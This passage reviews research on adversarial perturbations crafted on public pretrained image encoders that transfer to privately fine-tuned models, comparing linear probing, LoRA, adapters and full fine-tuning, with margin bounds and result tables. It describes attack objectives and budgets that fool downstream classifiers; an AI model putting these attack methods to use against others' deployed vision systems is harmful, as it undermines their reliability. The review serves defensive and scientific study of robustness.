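Lei and colleagues tested two other ways of measuring the match. With cosine similarity, the share of CIFAR-10 images that received the threat image's class was 100%, about 11% or zero, depending on the encoder. They attribute this to cosine similarity ignoring the length of the feature vector. Ignoring length is mostly harmless when an attack only has to move away from the clean features, but a targeted attack has to reach a particular point. This may not fully explain the results, since zero means that even images that really belonged to the target class were classified as something else. InfoNCE, which works for AdvEncoder, never got much above the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. Lei and colleagues point out that InfoNCE needs examples to move away from, and an attack that is meant to move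 every image to the same place has no natural source of them.

They also replaced the generator with a single pattern for all images. The average share of images reaching the target class dropped from nearly 100% to between 9% and 76%, depending on the dataset. Images start at different points in feature space, so each needs a different perturbation to reach the same point. However, a single pattern reached 89% on CIFAR-10 with a SimCLR encoder, so a universal targeted attack is sometimes possible.

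In most of their experiments, Lei and colleagues keep the encoder frozen, so the match in features carries over exactly to the private model. For fine-tuned encoders, they assume that pretraining has brought the weights close to their final values, so fine-tuning changes them little. The attack needs the fine-tuned encoder to keep placing the perturbed image and the threat image close together, even if it moves both. This is a stricter condition than for an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the image lands anywhere outside its own class.

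The table sets out the main differences between the five designs. None of them needs labels.

| Attack | Universal or sample-wise | Layer attacked | Data the attacker needs | Targeted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone attack, Arakelyan and colleagues | Sample-wise | Encoder output | The image to be attacked | No |
| PAP, Ban and Dong | Universal | First layer, or first two | Pretraining images (ImageNet); the noise version adds synthetic noise images | No |
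| DTA, Zheng and colleagues | Sample-wise | First layer, or four layers chosen from the later two-thirds | The image to be attacked | No |
| AdvEncoder, Zhou and colleagues | Universal, as a perturbation or a patch | Encoder output, plus a texture loss on the pixels | Any unlabelled images | No |
| TDAA, Lei and colleagues | Sample-wise, from a trained generator | Encoder output | Unlabelled images for training, one threat image and the image to be attacked | Yes |

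## Why can the perturbation still work after fine-tuning?

A perturbation made on the public encoder fools the private model if it also moves the private encoder's features far enough to make the private head's output wrong. Under linear probing the two encoders are identical, so the perturbation moves the features of both by the same amount, and the only uncertainty is whether that is enough to change the head's output.

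### How far the features have to move

With a linear head, class $b$ overtakes class $a$ when $(w_b - w_a)\cdot\Delta$ exceeds the lead of $a$ over $b$. Call that lead the margin, $m$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so a change of prediction requires

$$\|\Delta\| > \frac{m}{\|w_a - w_b\|}.$$

Suppose the clean features are $(2, 1)$ and the head uses $w_a = (1, 0)$ and $w_b = (0, 1)$. The scores are 2 and 1, so the margin is 1. The vector $w_a - w_b = (1, -1)$ has length 1.41, so the features have to move by more than $1/1.41 \approx 0.71$ to change the predicted class. A perturbation that moves them by $\Delta = (-0.8, 0.6)$, which has length 1, puts them at $(1.2, 1.6)$. Class $b$ now has the higher score, 1.6 to 1.2.

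Suppose another user trains a head on the same encoder and gets $w_b = (0, -1)$. The scores are 2 and −1, the margin is 3 and the required length is 2.12, so no movement of length 1 can change this prediction. The movement that fooled the first model only reduces the margin from 3 to 2.8.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, turned the same inequality into a guarantee for the defender. If the model predicts class $a$ for image $x$, with a margin $m_b$ over each other class $b$, then no perturbation smaller than $\epsilon$ can change the prediction, provided that

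$$\max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \min_{b\neq a}\frac{m_b}{\|w_a-w_b\|_2}.$$

The theorem assumes that the head is linear, but it holds however the encoder and head were trained and whichever norm limits the perturbation. Meeting the condition is enough to show that a model is safe, but a model that fails it isn't necessarily vulnerable, because its features can move a long way in a harmless direction.

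A companion theorem bounds the average damage. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the expected loss on clean images and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ the expected loss under the worst perturbation of each image. With probability at least $1-\rho$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} - \mathcal{L} \;\le\; L(W)\,C_1\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\|_2 \;+\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

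This theorem needs more assumptions. The head must again be linear. The loss must lie between 0 and $C_2$ and change at most $C_1$ times as fast as the scores. The $n$ images must be drawn independently from the distribution of interest, with the model fixed beforehand. $L(W)$ measures the size of the head's weights. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $L(W)$ is the length of the longest class vector, and $C_1$ is 2. The last term accounts for the limited sample and is about 1.4% of $C_2$ for 10,000 images and 95% confidence.

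Nern and colleagues call the average in the middle the "adversarial sensitivity score". Anyone with the encoder and some unlabelled images can estimate it before a head is trained.

Both results are loose in practice. Nern and colleagues fitted a linear CIFAR-10 classifier to an existing encoder trained on adversarial examples from CIFAR-100. Attacks raised the average loss by 0.74, while the upper limit calculated from the measured sensitivity and weights was about 8.6. The per-image condition held for 13.4% of test images, and the attack failed on all of them. But the model classified 42.2% of images correctly under attack, so the condition did not hold for most of the images on which the attack failed.

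### When the encoder's weights change

If the user also trains the encoder, the same perturbation moves the features by a different amount in the private model. Write $f'$ for the private encoder and $h(x) = f'(x) - f(x)$ for the shift that fine-tuning has caused in the features of image $x$. The movement inside the private model is then

$$\Delta' = f'(x+\delta) - f'(x) = \Delta + h(x+\delta) - h(x).$$

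If fine-tuning shifts the features of the clean and perturbed images equally, the last two terms cancel and the movement is the same as before, however large the shift. The attack weakens only when fine-tuning shifts their features differently. In the first example above, the perturbation lowered the lead of class $a$ by 1.4, when slightly more than 1 would have been enough. If the head and the margin stayed the same, fine-tuning would have to change the movement by at least 0.28 to make the attack fail. In practice, the head and the margin change too, which can help or hurt the attacker.

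An attack can survive even when all the features look different. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that compute the same function from different features. One network's features are the other's multiplied by an invertible matrix, and its head undoes the multiplication. Any change to the pixels then has the same effect on both outputs.

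By contrast, a perturbation added directly to the features works equally well on both networks only if their features line up in a particular way. If the matrix is a random rotation in 768 dimensions, the best feature perturbation for one network has, on average, about 3% of its original effect on the other, and that effect is as likely to be in the opposite direction as in the intended one. The attacks on public encoders use features to design the perturbation but apply it to pixels, so the private encoder converts it into its own features.

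Gupta and colleagues also trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Pixel perturbations made on some of them worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Perturbations added to internal features mostly failed to transfer, with occasional partial success at the first layer. This supports the idea that early features differ least between models, though only indirectly, because none of these networks was fine-tuned from another. The pixel result also means that successful transfer doesn't prove a fine-tuned model inherited its weakness from the pretrained encoder, because networks that share training data can have the same weaknesses without sharing any weights.

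### Non-robust features

Ordinary fine-tuning uses only clean images, so its loss doesn't penalise a strong response to a perturbation. The response should disappear only if removing it helps on clean images, or as a side effect of other changes. Zhang and colleagues think the response often stays because it is useful. They attribute the inherited weakness to non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the right class in ordinary images but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse.

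A toy example shows how a feature can be both useful and fragile. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose pictures of cats have a faint texture that makes the first half of these values 0.0005 brighter and the second half 0.0005 darker, and pictures of dogs have the opposite texture. A network can add up the first half and subtract the second. The total averages about +75 for cats and −75 for dogs. If each value also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of about 39, and its sign identifies the animal about 97% of the time. But an attacker who changes every value by 0.01 can shift the total by 1,505, twenty times the average signal.

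A person would recognise the cat by its shape and never notice this texture. Training a network only for accuracy does not favour the shape over the texture. If the texture also helps with a new task, fine-tuning favours keeping it. Zhang and colleagues therefore speculate that non-robust features are part of the reason pretraining improves accuracy.

A targeted universal perturbation is a pattern that makes a model assign almost any image to one chosen class. Researchers computed these perturbations for models trained on a synthetic dataset of the 26 letters, to see which features the models use. For a model fine-tuned from an ImageNet encoder, the pattern for "A" looked like noise, yet the model classified the pattern on its own as an "A" with 100% confidence. For a model trained from scratch, the pattern contained visible strokes of the letter. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned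 to recognize letters by features that mean nothing to people. This interpretation is based on looking at pictures for only a few letters, and it doesn't by itself show where those features came from.

### Comparisons with control models

The best evidence on where fine-tuned models get this vulnerability comes from Zhang and colleagues. They found that a universal perturbation made on the pretrained ImageNet model hurts fine-tuned models but hardly affects models trained from scratch. They measured the damage as a share of each model's clean accuracy, so the lower accuracy of most scratch-trained models doesn't explain the gap.

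The two kinds of model differ mainly in their starting weights, so the result supports the claim that starting from the public weights makes a model vulnerable to patterns made on those weights. The mechanism is still in some doubt, because the fine-tuned models were also more fragile under white-box attack, and perhaps any noise-like pattern would have hurt them more. Testing a pattern made on an unrelated encoder would have helped to rule this out.

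An earlier paper has something close to that comparison. Huan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*, took four image networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned each on three datasets: CIFAR-10, the object collection Caltech101 and a private set of insurance documents and photographs. Their attack perturbs each image to change the scores that a pretrained network gives to ImageNet's classes, whether or not those classes have anything to do with the picture. It allows changes of 10 brightness steps and uses no downstream training data. They ran it both on the network from which the target came and on the three others. Averaged over all networks and datasets, the results were:

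| Source of the perturbation | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| No perturbation (clean error) | 11.6% |
| A different pretrained network | 15.0% |
| The target's own pretrained network | 25.9% |

All four networks were trained on ImageNet, so shared training data alone seems to help the attacker little. Using the network that the target was fine-tuned from helps much more. But the four networks have different architectures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shared weights from that of shared architecture, and it includes no models trained from scratch.

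Huan and colleagues define these rates as the share of predictions that change, which would be zero without an attack. But the rates for their weakest attacks are just above the model's error rate on clean images, so they may have counted all errors, including those the model makes without an attack. Either way, their attack was much weaker than later ones.

One proposed explanation is a "mapping connection", in which each score of the fine-tuned model is roughly a weighted sum of the pretrained model's scores. The evidence comes from testing an ImageNet classifier on insurance pictures from categories it had not been trained on. It labelled 35% of the screenshots of chat records as "caldron", and it also tended to give pictures in each other category one particular wrong label. The pretrained scores therefore contain information about the new categories. This doesn't show that the new scores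 are weighted sums of the old ones, because even with a frozen encoder, a new head can use features that don't affect the ImageNet scores.

Another team, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), kept the architecture fixed in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. They crafted perturbations on one model and tested them on a second, whose training started from random weights, the first model's weights, or the weights of a third model that was also the starting point for the first. The two models' tasks had the same classes, so the attacker could use labels and an ordinary classification loss. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step as large as the whole perturbation budget.

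In one test, the first model was trained on handwritten digits from MNIST, and the second on those from USPS, another digit collection, using only 74 labelled examples. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 16 brightness steps. It was tested only on images that the second model had classified correctly.

| How the second model started | Accuracy on the first model's adversarial examples |
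|---|---|
| Random weights | Over 80% |
| The same third model as the first | 70.6% |
| The first model's weights | 17.5% |

Here the perturbation does more damage when the two models' weights are more directly related. The middle row applies to attackers who have someone else's fine-tuned model instead of the original encoder, since two models with a common ancestor can also share weaknesses. In a similar test with coloured digits, attacks transferred no better between models with a common ancestor than between independently trained models, by the paper's own measure. The paper suggests this is because the ancestor had learned plain handwritten digits, which look quite different.

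In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, fine-tuned models withstood white-box FGSM better than scratch-trained ones in all five tasks. MNIST classifiers fine-tuned from a model of house-number digits were 85.0% accurate under attack, compared with 50.9% for those trained from scratch. Shared weights can explain why the fine-tuned models were still usually more vulnerable to perturbations from their source, but general fragility can't.

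The white-box result contradicts the later ImageNet study, in which fine-tuning made models more vulnerable to attack, even by FGSM. The 2020 experiments mostly used small networks, simple digit images and few downstream labels, any of which might explain the contradiction.

### What changes inside the encoder

Other evidence is correlational, because the researchers measured how much fine-tuned models resemble their encoders but did not vary that resemblance to see whether the attack's success changed.

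Zhang and colleagues compared the features of different models with canonical correlation analysis. This method finds weighted sums of each model's neurons whose responses to the same images correlate as strongly as possible, repeats the search for sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. For most datasets, the fine-tuned model was more similar to the ImageNet model than to a model trained from scratch on the same task. This is consistent with the fine-tuned model inheriting features from the ImageNet model, but the shared features may not be the ones that make it vulnerable to the attack.

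They also tracked when the weakness appears by testing universal perturbations made on the finished letter classifiers on the same models earlier in training. For the fine-tuned model, the success rate was already very high in the first batches, when it had seen hardly any letters. It was unlikely to have learned many new features from so few letters, so the features the perturbations exploit probably came from pretraining. However, this test covers only synthetic letters, not photographs.

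Ban and Dong compared each layer's public and fine-tuned weights and found that early layers change least. They measured the Frobenius norm of the difference, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It grew with depth in two SimCLR networks and an MAE vision transformer.

The norm also depends on how many weights a layer has. In a standard ResNet-50, the last group of layers has about 69 times as many weights as the first main group, so its norm would be about eight times as large even if every weight changed by the same amount. Layer size can't explain the trend in the vision transformer, whose blocks are all the same size.

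The weights in early layers change little during fine-tuning, which could explain why perturbations aimed at those layers still work. But Zhang and colleagues found that early features are also relatively similar between fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch. The perturbations might therefore exploit edges and textures that most image networks detect, whether or not they were fine-tuned from the public encoder. Ban and Dong attacked only fine-tuned models, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

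One of their results is hard to explain if the attack survives simply because the weights stay close to their public values. On STL10, a dataset of ten kinds of object, a model fine-tuned for five epochs (passes through the training data) had 95.4% accuracy on clean images and 55.0% with the universal pattern added. By epoch 19, clean accuracy had risen by 1.6 points, but accuracy with the pattern had fallen to 29.0%. The extra training presumably moved the weights further from their public values, yet it made the model more vulnerable. It might have made the model rely more on features that the pattern disturbs, but the experiment doesn't test this.

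Ban and Dong offer another explanation, based on gradients. While making a universal pattern, they measured the average cosine similarity between gradients from different images, which they call gradient alignment. High alignment means that nearly the same change to the pixels works for every picture, so that change might also work for pictures from a new task. On a SimCLR ResNet-101, the alignment was 0.61 for their own attack and 0.002 for an older label-based one, and their attack did much better on downstream tasks.

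They report a positive correlation between alignment and success rate across eight attacks, but it depends entirely on including their own attack. Among the other seven, the correlation is slightly negative, at about −0.24. On the MAE transformer, another feature-based attack had nearly the same alignment as theirs (0.128 against 0.139) but a much lower success rate (53% against 94%).

The quantity that matters is the difference between $h(x+\delta)$ and $h(x)$, and Zheng and colleagues came closest to measuring it. They compared the layer 8 tokens of the public encoder with those of a fine-tuned model, using both clean and perturbed images. The two models' tokens were more similar for perturbed images than for clean ones. Fine-tuning had apparently changed the encoder's response to clean images more than its response to the attack. The similarity was even greater for models fine-tuned with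 parameter-efficient methods.

This is roughly what we would expect if fine-tuning adjusts only what the clean training images activate in the encoder. However, the comparison uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the shift, and it leaves out perturbations that failed to transfer. It therefore can't show that agreement between the models makes an attack succeed.

### Distance between the two tasks

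One might expect the public encoder's weaknesses to matter most when the downstream pictures resemble its training data. For white-box attacks, the evidence points the other way. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each downstream dataset lies from ImageNet in the pretrained model's feature space, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(p,q) = \sup_{J\in\mathcal{J}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}[J(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{z'\sim q}[J(z')]\big)$$

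Here $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of features from the two datasets, and $\mathcal{J}$ is a set of smooth test functions of limited size. The result is zero if every such function has the same average on both datasets, and it grows as the datasets become easier to tell apart.

Across seven datasets, fine-tuned models lost a larger share of their accuracy under white-box attack the further the task was from ImageNet, and they lost almost all of it at distances above 1.0. Nern and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an encoder trained to be robust on ImageNet, whose sensitivity score was 1.3 on ImageNet images, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on small greyscale images of clothing. Both results are correlations over a few datasets that also differ in resolution and difficulty.

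Perturbations seem to transfer better when the source and target tasks are similar. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* fine-tuned MNIST classifiers on 5,000 training images each, starting from models trained on either USPS handwritten digits, which resemble MNIST, or house numbers, which resemble it less. Starting from USPS gave higher clean accuracy and better white-box robustness, but also made the classifier more vulnerable to perturbations made on the source model. Features learned from a distant source may be fragile on the new images, while those learned from a close source may still respond to the same perturbations. This explanation is plausible but untested beyond two sources, both of them digit datasets.

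## How do linear probing, adapters and full fine-tuning compare?

Attacks made on a public encoder work best against models built by linear probing, which trains only a new classifier on top of the encoder. Full fine-tuning usually lowers the success rate, but the reduction ranges from almost nothing to more than 70 percentage points, depending on the dataset, the encoder and the attack. LoRA and adapters tend to leave a model more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does, although the strongest attacks fool all these models so often that the difference nearly disappears.

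### The first attacks, on retrained last layers

*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem when most public image models were classifiers trained on labelled pictures. It calls the public network the "teacher" and the private one the "student". To make the student, a user copies every layer of the teacher except the last, adds a new classification layer, freezes the first $K$ layers and trains the rest. Freezing everything except the new layer is linear probing, and freezing nothing is full fine-tuning.

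Their attack changes an image until its features at layer $K$ resemble those of a target picture. Lei and colleagues later built the same idea into a generator. For an untargeted attack, they tried five target pictures and kept the closest match. They limited the change with DSSIM, which measures visible structural difference between two images on a scale from 0 to 1, and attacked only images the student had classified correctly.

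| Task | Teacher | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 65 people | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises of 1,000 people | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 kinds of traffic sign | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| 102 kinds of flower | ResNet-50 | None | 1.1% | 37.3% |

Attack success falls as the user trains more layers, but the tasks, teacher models and DSSIM limits also differ. For each task, Wang and colleagues used whichever training method gave the highest clean accuracy, so the table never compares two methods on the same task. The iris model was also unusually sensitive to noise, and untargeted attacks fooled it nearly every time, whichever layer they aimed at.

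Two other results make it more likely that the training method matters. When Wang and colleagues attacked each layer of the traffic-sign teacher in turn, success peaked at layer 10, the last one the student had kept frozen. Beyond that layer, the student's features no longer matched the teacher's. They also trained a second classifier on the same 102 flower classes, starting from VGG16 and retraining only the last layer. At the same DSSIM limit, the attack on this model succeeded 99.4% of the time. They don't specify whether the attack was targeted, but the rate is far above both figures for the fully fine-tuned flower model. The two flower models have different teachers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method either.

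A user can't always choose the safer method, because it may be less accurate. The face model was 98.6% accurate with only its last layer retrained and 75.9% accurate after full fine-tuning, presumably because 90 pictures per person were too few to train the whole network. For traffic signs, full fine-tuning was more accurate, at 94.4% compared with 62.5% when only the last layer was retrained.

Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, designed an attack that needs no target picture. As Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, write it, the attacker solves

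$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f(x+\delta) - m\,e_1\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $e_1$ is a vector with 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, and $m$ is a large number such as 1,000. Expanding the square gives $\|f(x+\delta)\|^2 - 2m f_1(x+\delta) + m^2$. With such a large $m$, the middle term dominates, so the attack mostly makes the first feature as large as possible. A linear head multiplies that feature by a different weight for each class. Once the feature is large enough, the class with the largest weight wins, whatever the picture contains. The attacker doesn't know in advance which class that will be, but can repeat the attack with other features to trigger other classes.

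Rezaei and Liu also tested student models with several new layers on top of the encoder. The attack became slightly less effective as they added layers, which they attribute to the new layers spreading the one large value over many neurons. Clean accuracy also fell, because the dataset was too small to train the extra layers. The experiment changed only the layers after the encoder, so we can't infer from it how well the attack works when the user retrains the encoder.

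### The same attack after full fine-tuning

Chin and colleagues ran this attack on models built from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and on models of the same design trained from scratch. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the clean image correctly. The table gives the success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Trained from scratch |
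|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 96.1% (84.2%) | 89.4% (81.8%) | 6.0% (70.8%) |
| Birds | 96.5% (67.0%) | 50.3% (77.7%) | 6.1% (69.8%) |
| Human actions | 92.5% (73.6%) | 73.8% (77.2%) | 5.8% (51.9%) |
| Indoor scenes | 89.0% (72.5%) | 54.8% (75.4%) | 6.7% (59.9%) |
| Flowers | 86.4% (88.5%) | 14.1% (95.7%) | 3.0% (87.4%) |
| Average | 92.1% (77.2%) | 56.5% (81.6%) | 5.5% (67.9%) |

With the same encoder, datasets and attack, full fine-tuning led to a lower attack success rate than linear probing on every dataset. The fully fine-tuned models were still, on average, about ten times as vulnerable as the models trained from scratch.

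The perturbation budget was very large, at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 102 brightness steps), or ten times what Zheng and colleagues used. This makes the scratch-trained models an important control, because perturbations that simply ruined the pictures would have fooled them too. The success rates on the other models would presumably be lower at a more usual budget.

On the dog breeds, the linear probe was more accurate than the fully fine-tuned model but still more vulnerable. That dataset is a subset of ImageNet, so the encoder had already learned from those pictures and fine-tuning had little to add. The result suggests that linear probes are not easier to fool just because they are worse classifiers with smaller margins between classes.

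Training the encoder raised clean accuracy by about 11 points on birds and 7 on flowers, and it also reduced the attack's success most on these two datasets. We would expect this pattern if the attack fails when the new task makes the encoder change, but five datasets alone are too few to establish that explanation.

### White-box accuracy of the three kinds of model

Zhang and colleagues made a similar three-way comparison with ResNet-18 models, but attacked each model using its own gradients. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

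| Dataset | Trained from scratch | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 60.6% → 40.2% | 86.5% → 3.4% | 89.8% → 15.7% |
| NICO (animals and vehicles) | 81.3% → 53.5% | 91.0% → 10.3% | 94.3% → 28.3% |
| Flowers | 61.3% → 56.0% | 88.0% → 8.2% | 92.0% → 27.9% |
| Cars | 74.5% → 53.6% | 41.9% → 0.1% | 81.3% → 18.6% |
| Food | 74.5% → 28.2% | 58.6% → 0.7% | 78.9% → 22.3% |
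| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% → 57.3% | 78.5% → 0.0% | 95.5% → 1.3% |
| Synthetic letters | 100% → 99.9% | 59.6% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 2.9% |

The budget of 0.5 is probably half a brightness step. Zhang and colleagues reuse the robust pretraining from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), which gives its smallest pixel budget as 0.5/255. Ordinary image files store whole brightness steps, so saving the picture could erase much of such a small change. To preserve it, the attacker would need to feed unrounded values to the model.

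These figures don't measure transfer. This matters fairly little for a linear probe, because an attacker with the public encoder lacks only the head, but the same attacker lacks all the final weights of a fully fine-tuned model. The gap between the two methods is therefore probably wider for transfer attacks than in this table.

Ten-step PGD also makes the scratch-trained models look more robust than they are. At the same budget, AutoAttack, a standard combination of stronger attacks, cut accuracy on Pets to 5.6% for the scratch-trained model and 1.0% for the fully fine-tuned one. On Flowers it reversed the order, cutting the scratch-trained model to 3.5% and the fine-tuned one to 11.4%. Zhang and colleagues give no AutoAttack results for linear probes.

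### LoRA and AdaptFormer

Zheng and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with two parameter-efficient methods, LoRA and AdaptFormer. They used each method to fine-tune three vision transformers of the same size, pretrained on ImageNet with AugReg, MAE and DINO, on each of ten datasets, producing 90 models. Three datasets have broad classes, such as "ship" and "truck", and seven have finer ones, such as car models or bird species. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 10 brightness steps.

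Besides their own attack, DTA, they tested Ban and Dong's universal pattern, PAP, and an older sample-wise attack called NRDM, which distorts the features of one layer as much as possible. Average success rates over the three encoders and ten datasets were:

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| NRDM | 82.5% | 85.8% | 92.5% |
| PAP | 50.7% | 63.2% | 66.5% |

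All three attacks did worst against full fine-tuning, by about 2 points for DTA and 12 to 16 points for PAP. Chance-level error on these datasets averages about 95% or 96%, so DTA has almost no room to do better against LoRA or AdaptFormer than against full fine-tuning.

The small gap for DTA comes almost entirely from two of the thirty combinations of encoder and dataset: DINO on CIFAR-10 and DINO on SVHN, the house-number digits. Without them, DTA's averages are 95.8% for full fine-tuning, 96.0% for LoRA and 95.7% for AdaptFormer. DINO on SVHN shows how large the difference can be when there is room for one:

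| DINO on SVHN | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Error with PAP | 5.4% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| Error with NRDM | 13.7% | 62.6% | 85.2% |
| Error with DTA | 37.1% | 78.0% | 90.3% |

Of the three models, PAP barely affects the fully fine-tuned one but makes the other two wrong on most images. All three are almost equally accurate on clean images, so clean accuracy can't explain the difference.

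With AugReg on SVHN, DTA's success rates are in the reverse order, at 89.9% for full fine-tuning, 81.6% for LoRA and 76.9% for AdaptFormer. This reversal may mean little, because a model that gives the same answer for every SVHN image is wrong on about 80% to 94% of them, depending on the digit. Most of the difference could therefore come from which wrong answers the models tend to give.

PAP is the most informative of the three attacks here because it stays well below the ceiling on two of the encoders. Its success rates include ordinary mistakes, though, and the clean error differs between fine-tuning methods. Subtracting the clean error gives the average rise in error that PAP causes, in percentage points:

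| Encoder | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 21.0 | 29.8 | 29.7 |
| DINO | 11.3 | 35.5 | 41.4 |

For DINO, the rise is smallest under full fine-tuning on all ten datasets. For AugReg, the same is true on every dataset except one of textures. SVHN inflates the AugReg gap. Without SVHN, the AugReg rises are 20.3, 24.0 and 26.4 points, a fairly modest difference, while the DINO gap stays large, at 12.3, 30.1 and 36.9 points. MAE adds little to this comparison because PAP reaches about 95% whichever method the user chose.

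Zheng and colleagues also attacked two models with much larger task heads, fine-tuned from the MAE encoder. DTA lowered an object detector's mean average precision from 51.5 to 35.6, although it changed only one corner of each picture. For a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, the score for overlap with the correct regions fell from 48.1 to 15.5. Adding many new layers on top of the encoder evidently doesn't remove the weakness.

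### When full fine-tuning changes little

Full fine-tuning allows all the weights to change, but they may not change much. Wang and colleagues followed a PyTorch tutorial to build a classifier that tells ants from bees. Their targeted attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when they had retrained only the last layer, and 87.4% after full fine-tuning. They suggest that 25 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 barely changed the weights. With only two classes, any mistake is also the one the attacker wants, so these rates are closer to the untargeted rates for the other tasks, but this doesn't explain why the two training methods gave such similar results.

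Zhou and colleagues tested whether full fine-tuning defends against AdvEncoder. They fine-tuned all the weights of an encoder pretrained with MoCo v2+, a contrastive method, on CIFAR-10, STL10, traffic signs and ImageNet classes. They report that the attack remained highly effective, but show the results only as curves. With the encoder frozen, AdvEncoder's universal perturbation had success rates of 82.3%, 53.2%, 70.9% and 74.0% on the four datasets. The encoder may not have changed much during fine-tuning, as in the ants-and-bees example, because they used only a small amount of data.

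Attacks also succeeded somewhat less often with more training data in Chin and colleagues' experiments. They used DELTA, a form of full fine-tuning that penalises the model for moving its features away from the public encoder's. The average success rate was 79.2% with a third of the training data, 78.2% with two thirds and 74.3% with all of it. Most of the decline came from the bird and indoor-scene datasets, and the rates for dogs and human actions hardly changed.

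Longer fine-tuning doesn't always weaken the attack. In Ban and Dong's STL10 experiment, the universal pattern was more effective after 19 epochs than after five.

### Do frozen weights preserve the weakness?

Zheng and colleagues attribute the greater vulnerability of LoRA and AdaptFormer models to their frozen weights, which keep the public encoder's weaknesses in place. For linear probing this is straightforward, since the encoder is the same. It is less clear for LoRA. After training, the user can add LoRA's learned matrix to the frozen one:

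$$W' = W_0 + \Delta W$$

Adding a LoRA update $\Delta W$ to the frozen weights $W_0$ gives an ordinary network with weights $W' = W_0 + \Delta W$. If full fine-tuning produced the same $W'$, the two models would be identical, and every attack would work equally well on both. Freezing $W_0$ can therefore affect transfer only by changing the final weights. LoRA restricts the rank of $\Delta W$, but a low-rank matrix can still be large.

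The results for NRDM on the MAE encoder fit this objection. The attack's average success rate was 71.4% for full fine-tuning, 73.0% for LoRA and 90.4% for AdaptFormer. Both parameter-efficient methods freeze the original weights, but here LoRA's rate was much closer to that of full fine-tuning than to AdaptFormer's.

Attacks do not always transfer, even when the encoder is frozen. Wang and colleagues tested their students on images from a strong label-based attack, which looks for a small change that pushes an image across one of the teacher's class boundaries. Fewer than 0.3% of the images fooled the students, even though two of the students had all but their last layer frozen. To transfer, a perturbation has to move the features far enough to change the prediction of a different head.

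A better explanation is that the attack works when the private encoder still responds to images much as the public one does. Chin and colleagues tested two methods that train all the weights but keep the model close to its starting point. L2-SP penalises changes in the weights, while DELTA penalises changes in the features.

| Training method | Average success rate | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
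| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 56.5% | 81.6% |
| L2-SP | 64.0% | 81.9% |
| DELTA | 74.3% | 83.0% |
| Linear probing | 92.1% | 77.2% |

The first three methods had similar clean accuracy, but the models that stayed closer to the public encoder were more vulnerable on average. On human actions, ordinary fine-tuning and L2-SP were both 77.2% accurate, but the attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against ordinary fine-tuning and 92.2% of the time against L2-SP. On birds, where their accuracy was also nearly equal, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time against both.

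Chin and colleagues found that, across all their methods and datasets, attacks succeeded less often on models that were further from the public model, whether they measured distance in weights or in features. The models trained from scratch probably account for part of this correlation, since they are far from the public model and hard to attack.

Chin and colleagues also ran DELTA from random starting weights to separate the effect of inherited weights from that of similar features. The model still learned to imitate the public encoder's features on the training images, and its average clean accuracy was 81.7%, close to the 83.0% of ordinary DELTA. The attack's average success fell from 74.3% to 31.8%. Models trained from scratch without imitation were fooled only 5.5% of the time, so imitating the features makes a model more vulnerable, but starting from the public weights adds much more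 vulnerability. They suggest that imitation makes the two networks alike only near the training images, which are few. The two versions of DELTA also differed in training length and other settings, which may account for some of the gap.

None of these experiments compares all the methods under the same conditions. Chin and colleagues tested no adapters or LoRA, and Zheng and colleagues tested no linear probes, so their results don't show whether a LoRA model is safer than a linear probe on the same encoder. The experiments also don't match the methods by how much the encoder changed. A fairer test would vary the learning rate and training length for each method, then compare models with equal clean accuracy and equal distance from the public encoder's features. It would also need an attack budget small enough to keep success rates well below chance-level error.

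## How much does knowing the fine-tuning details add?

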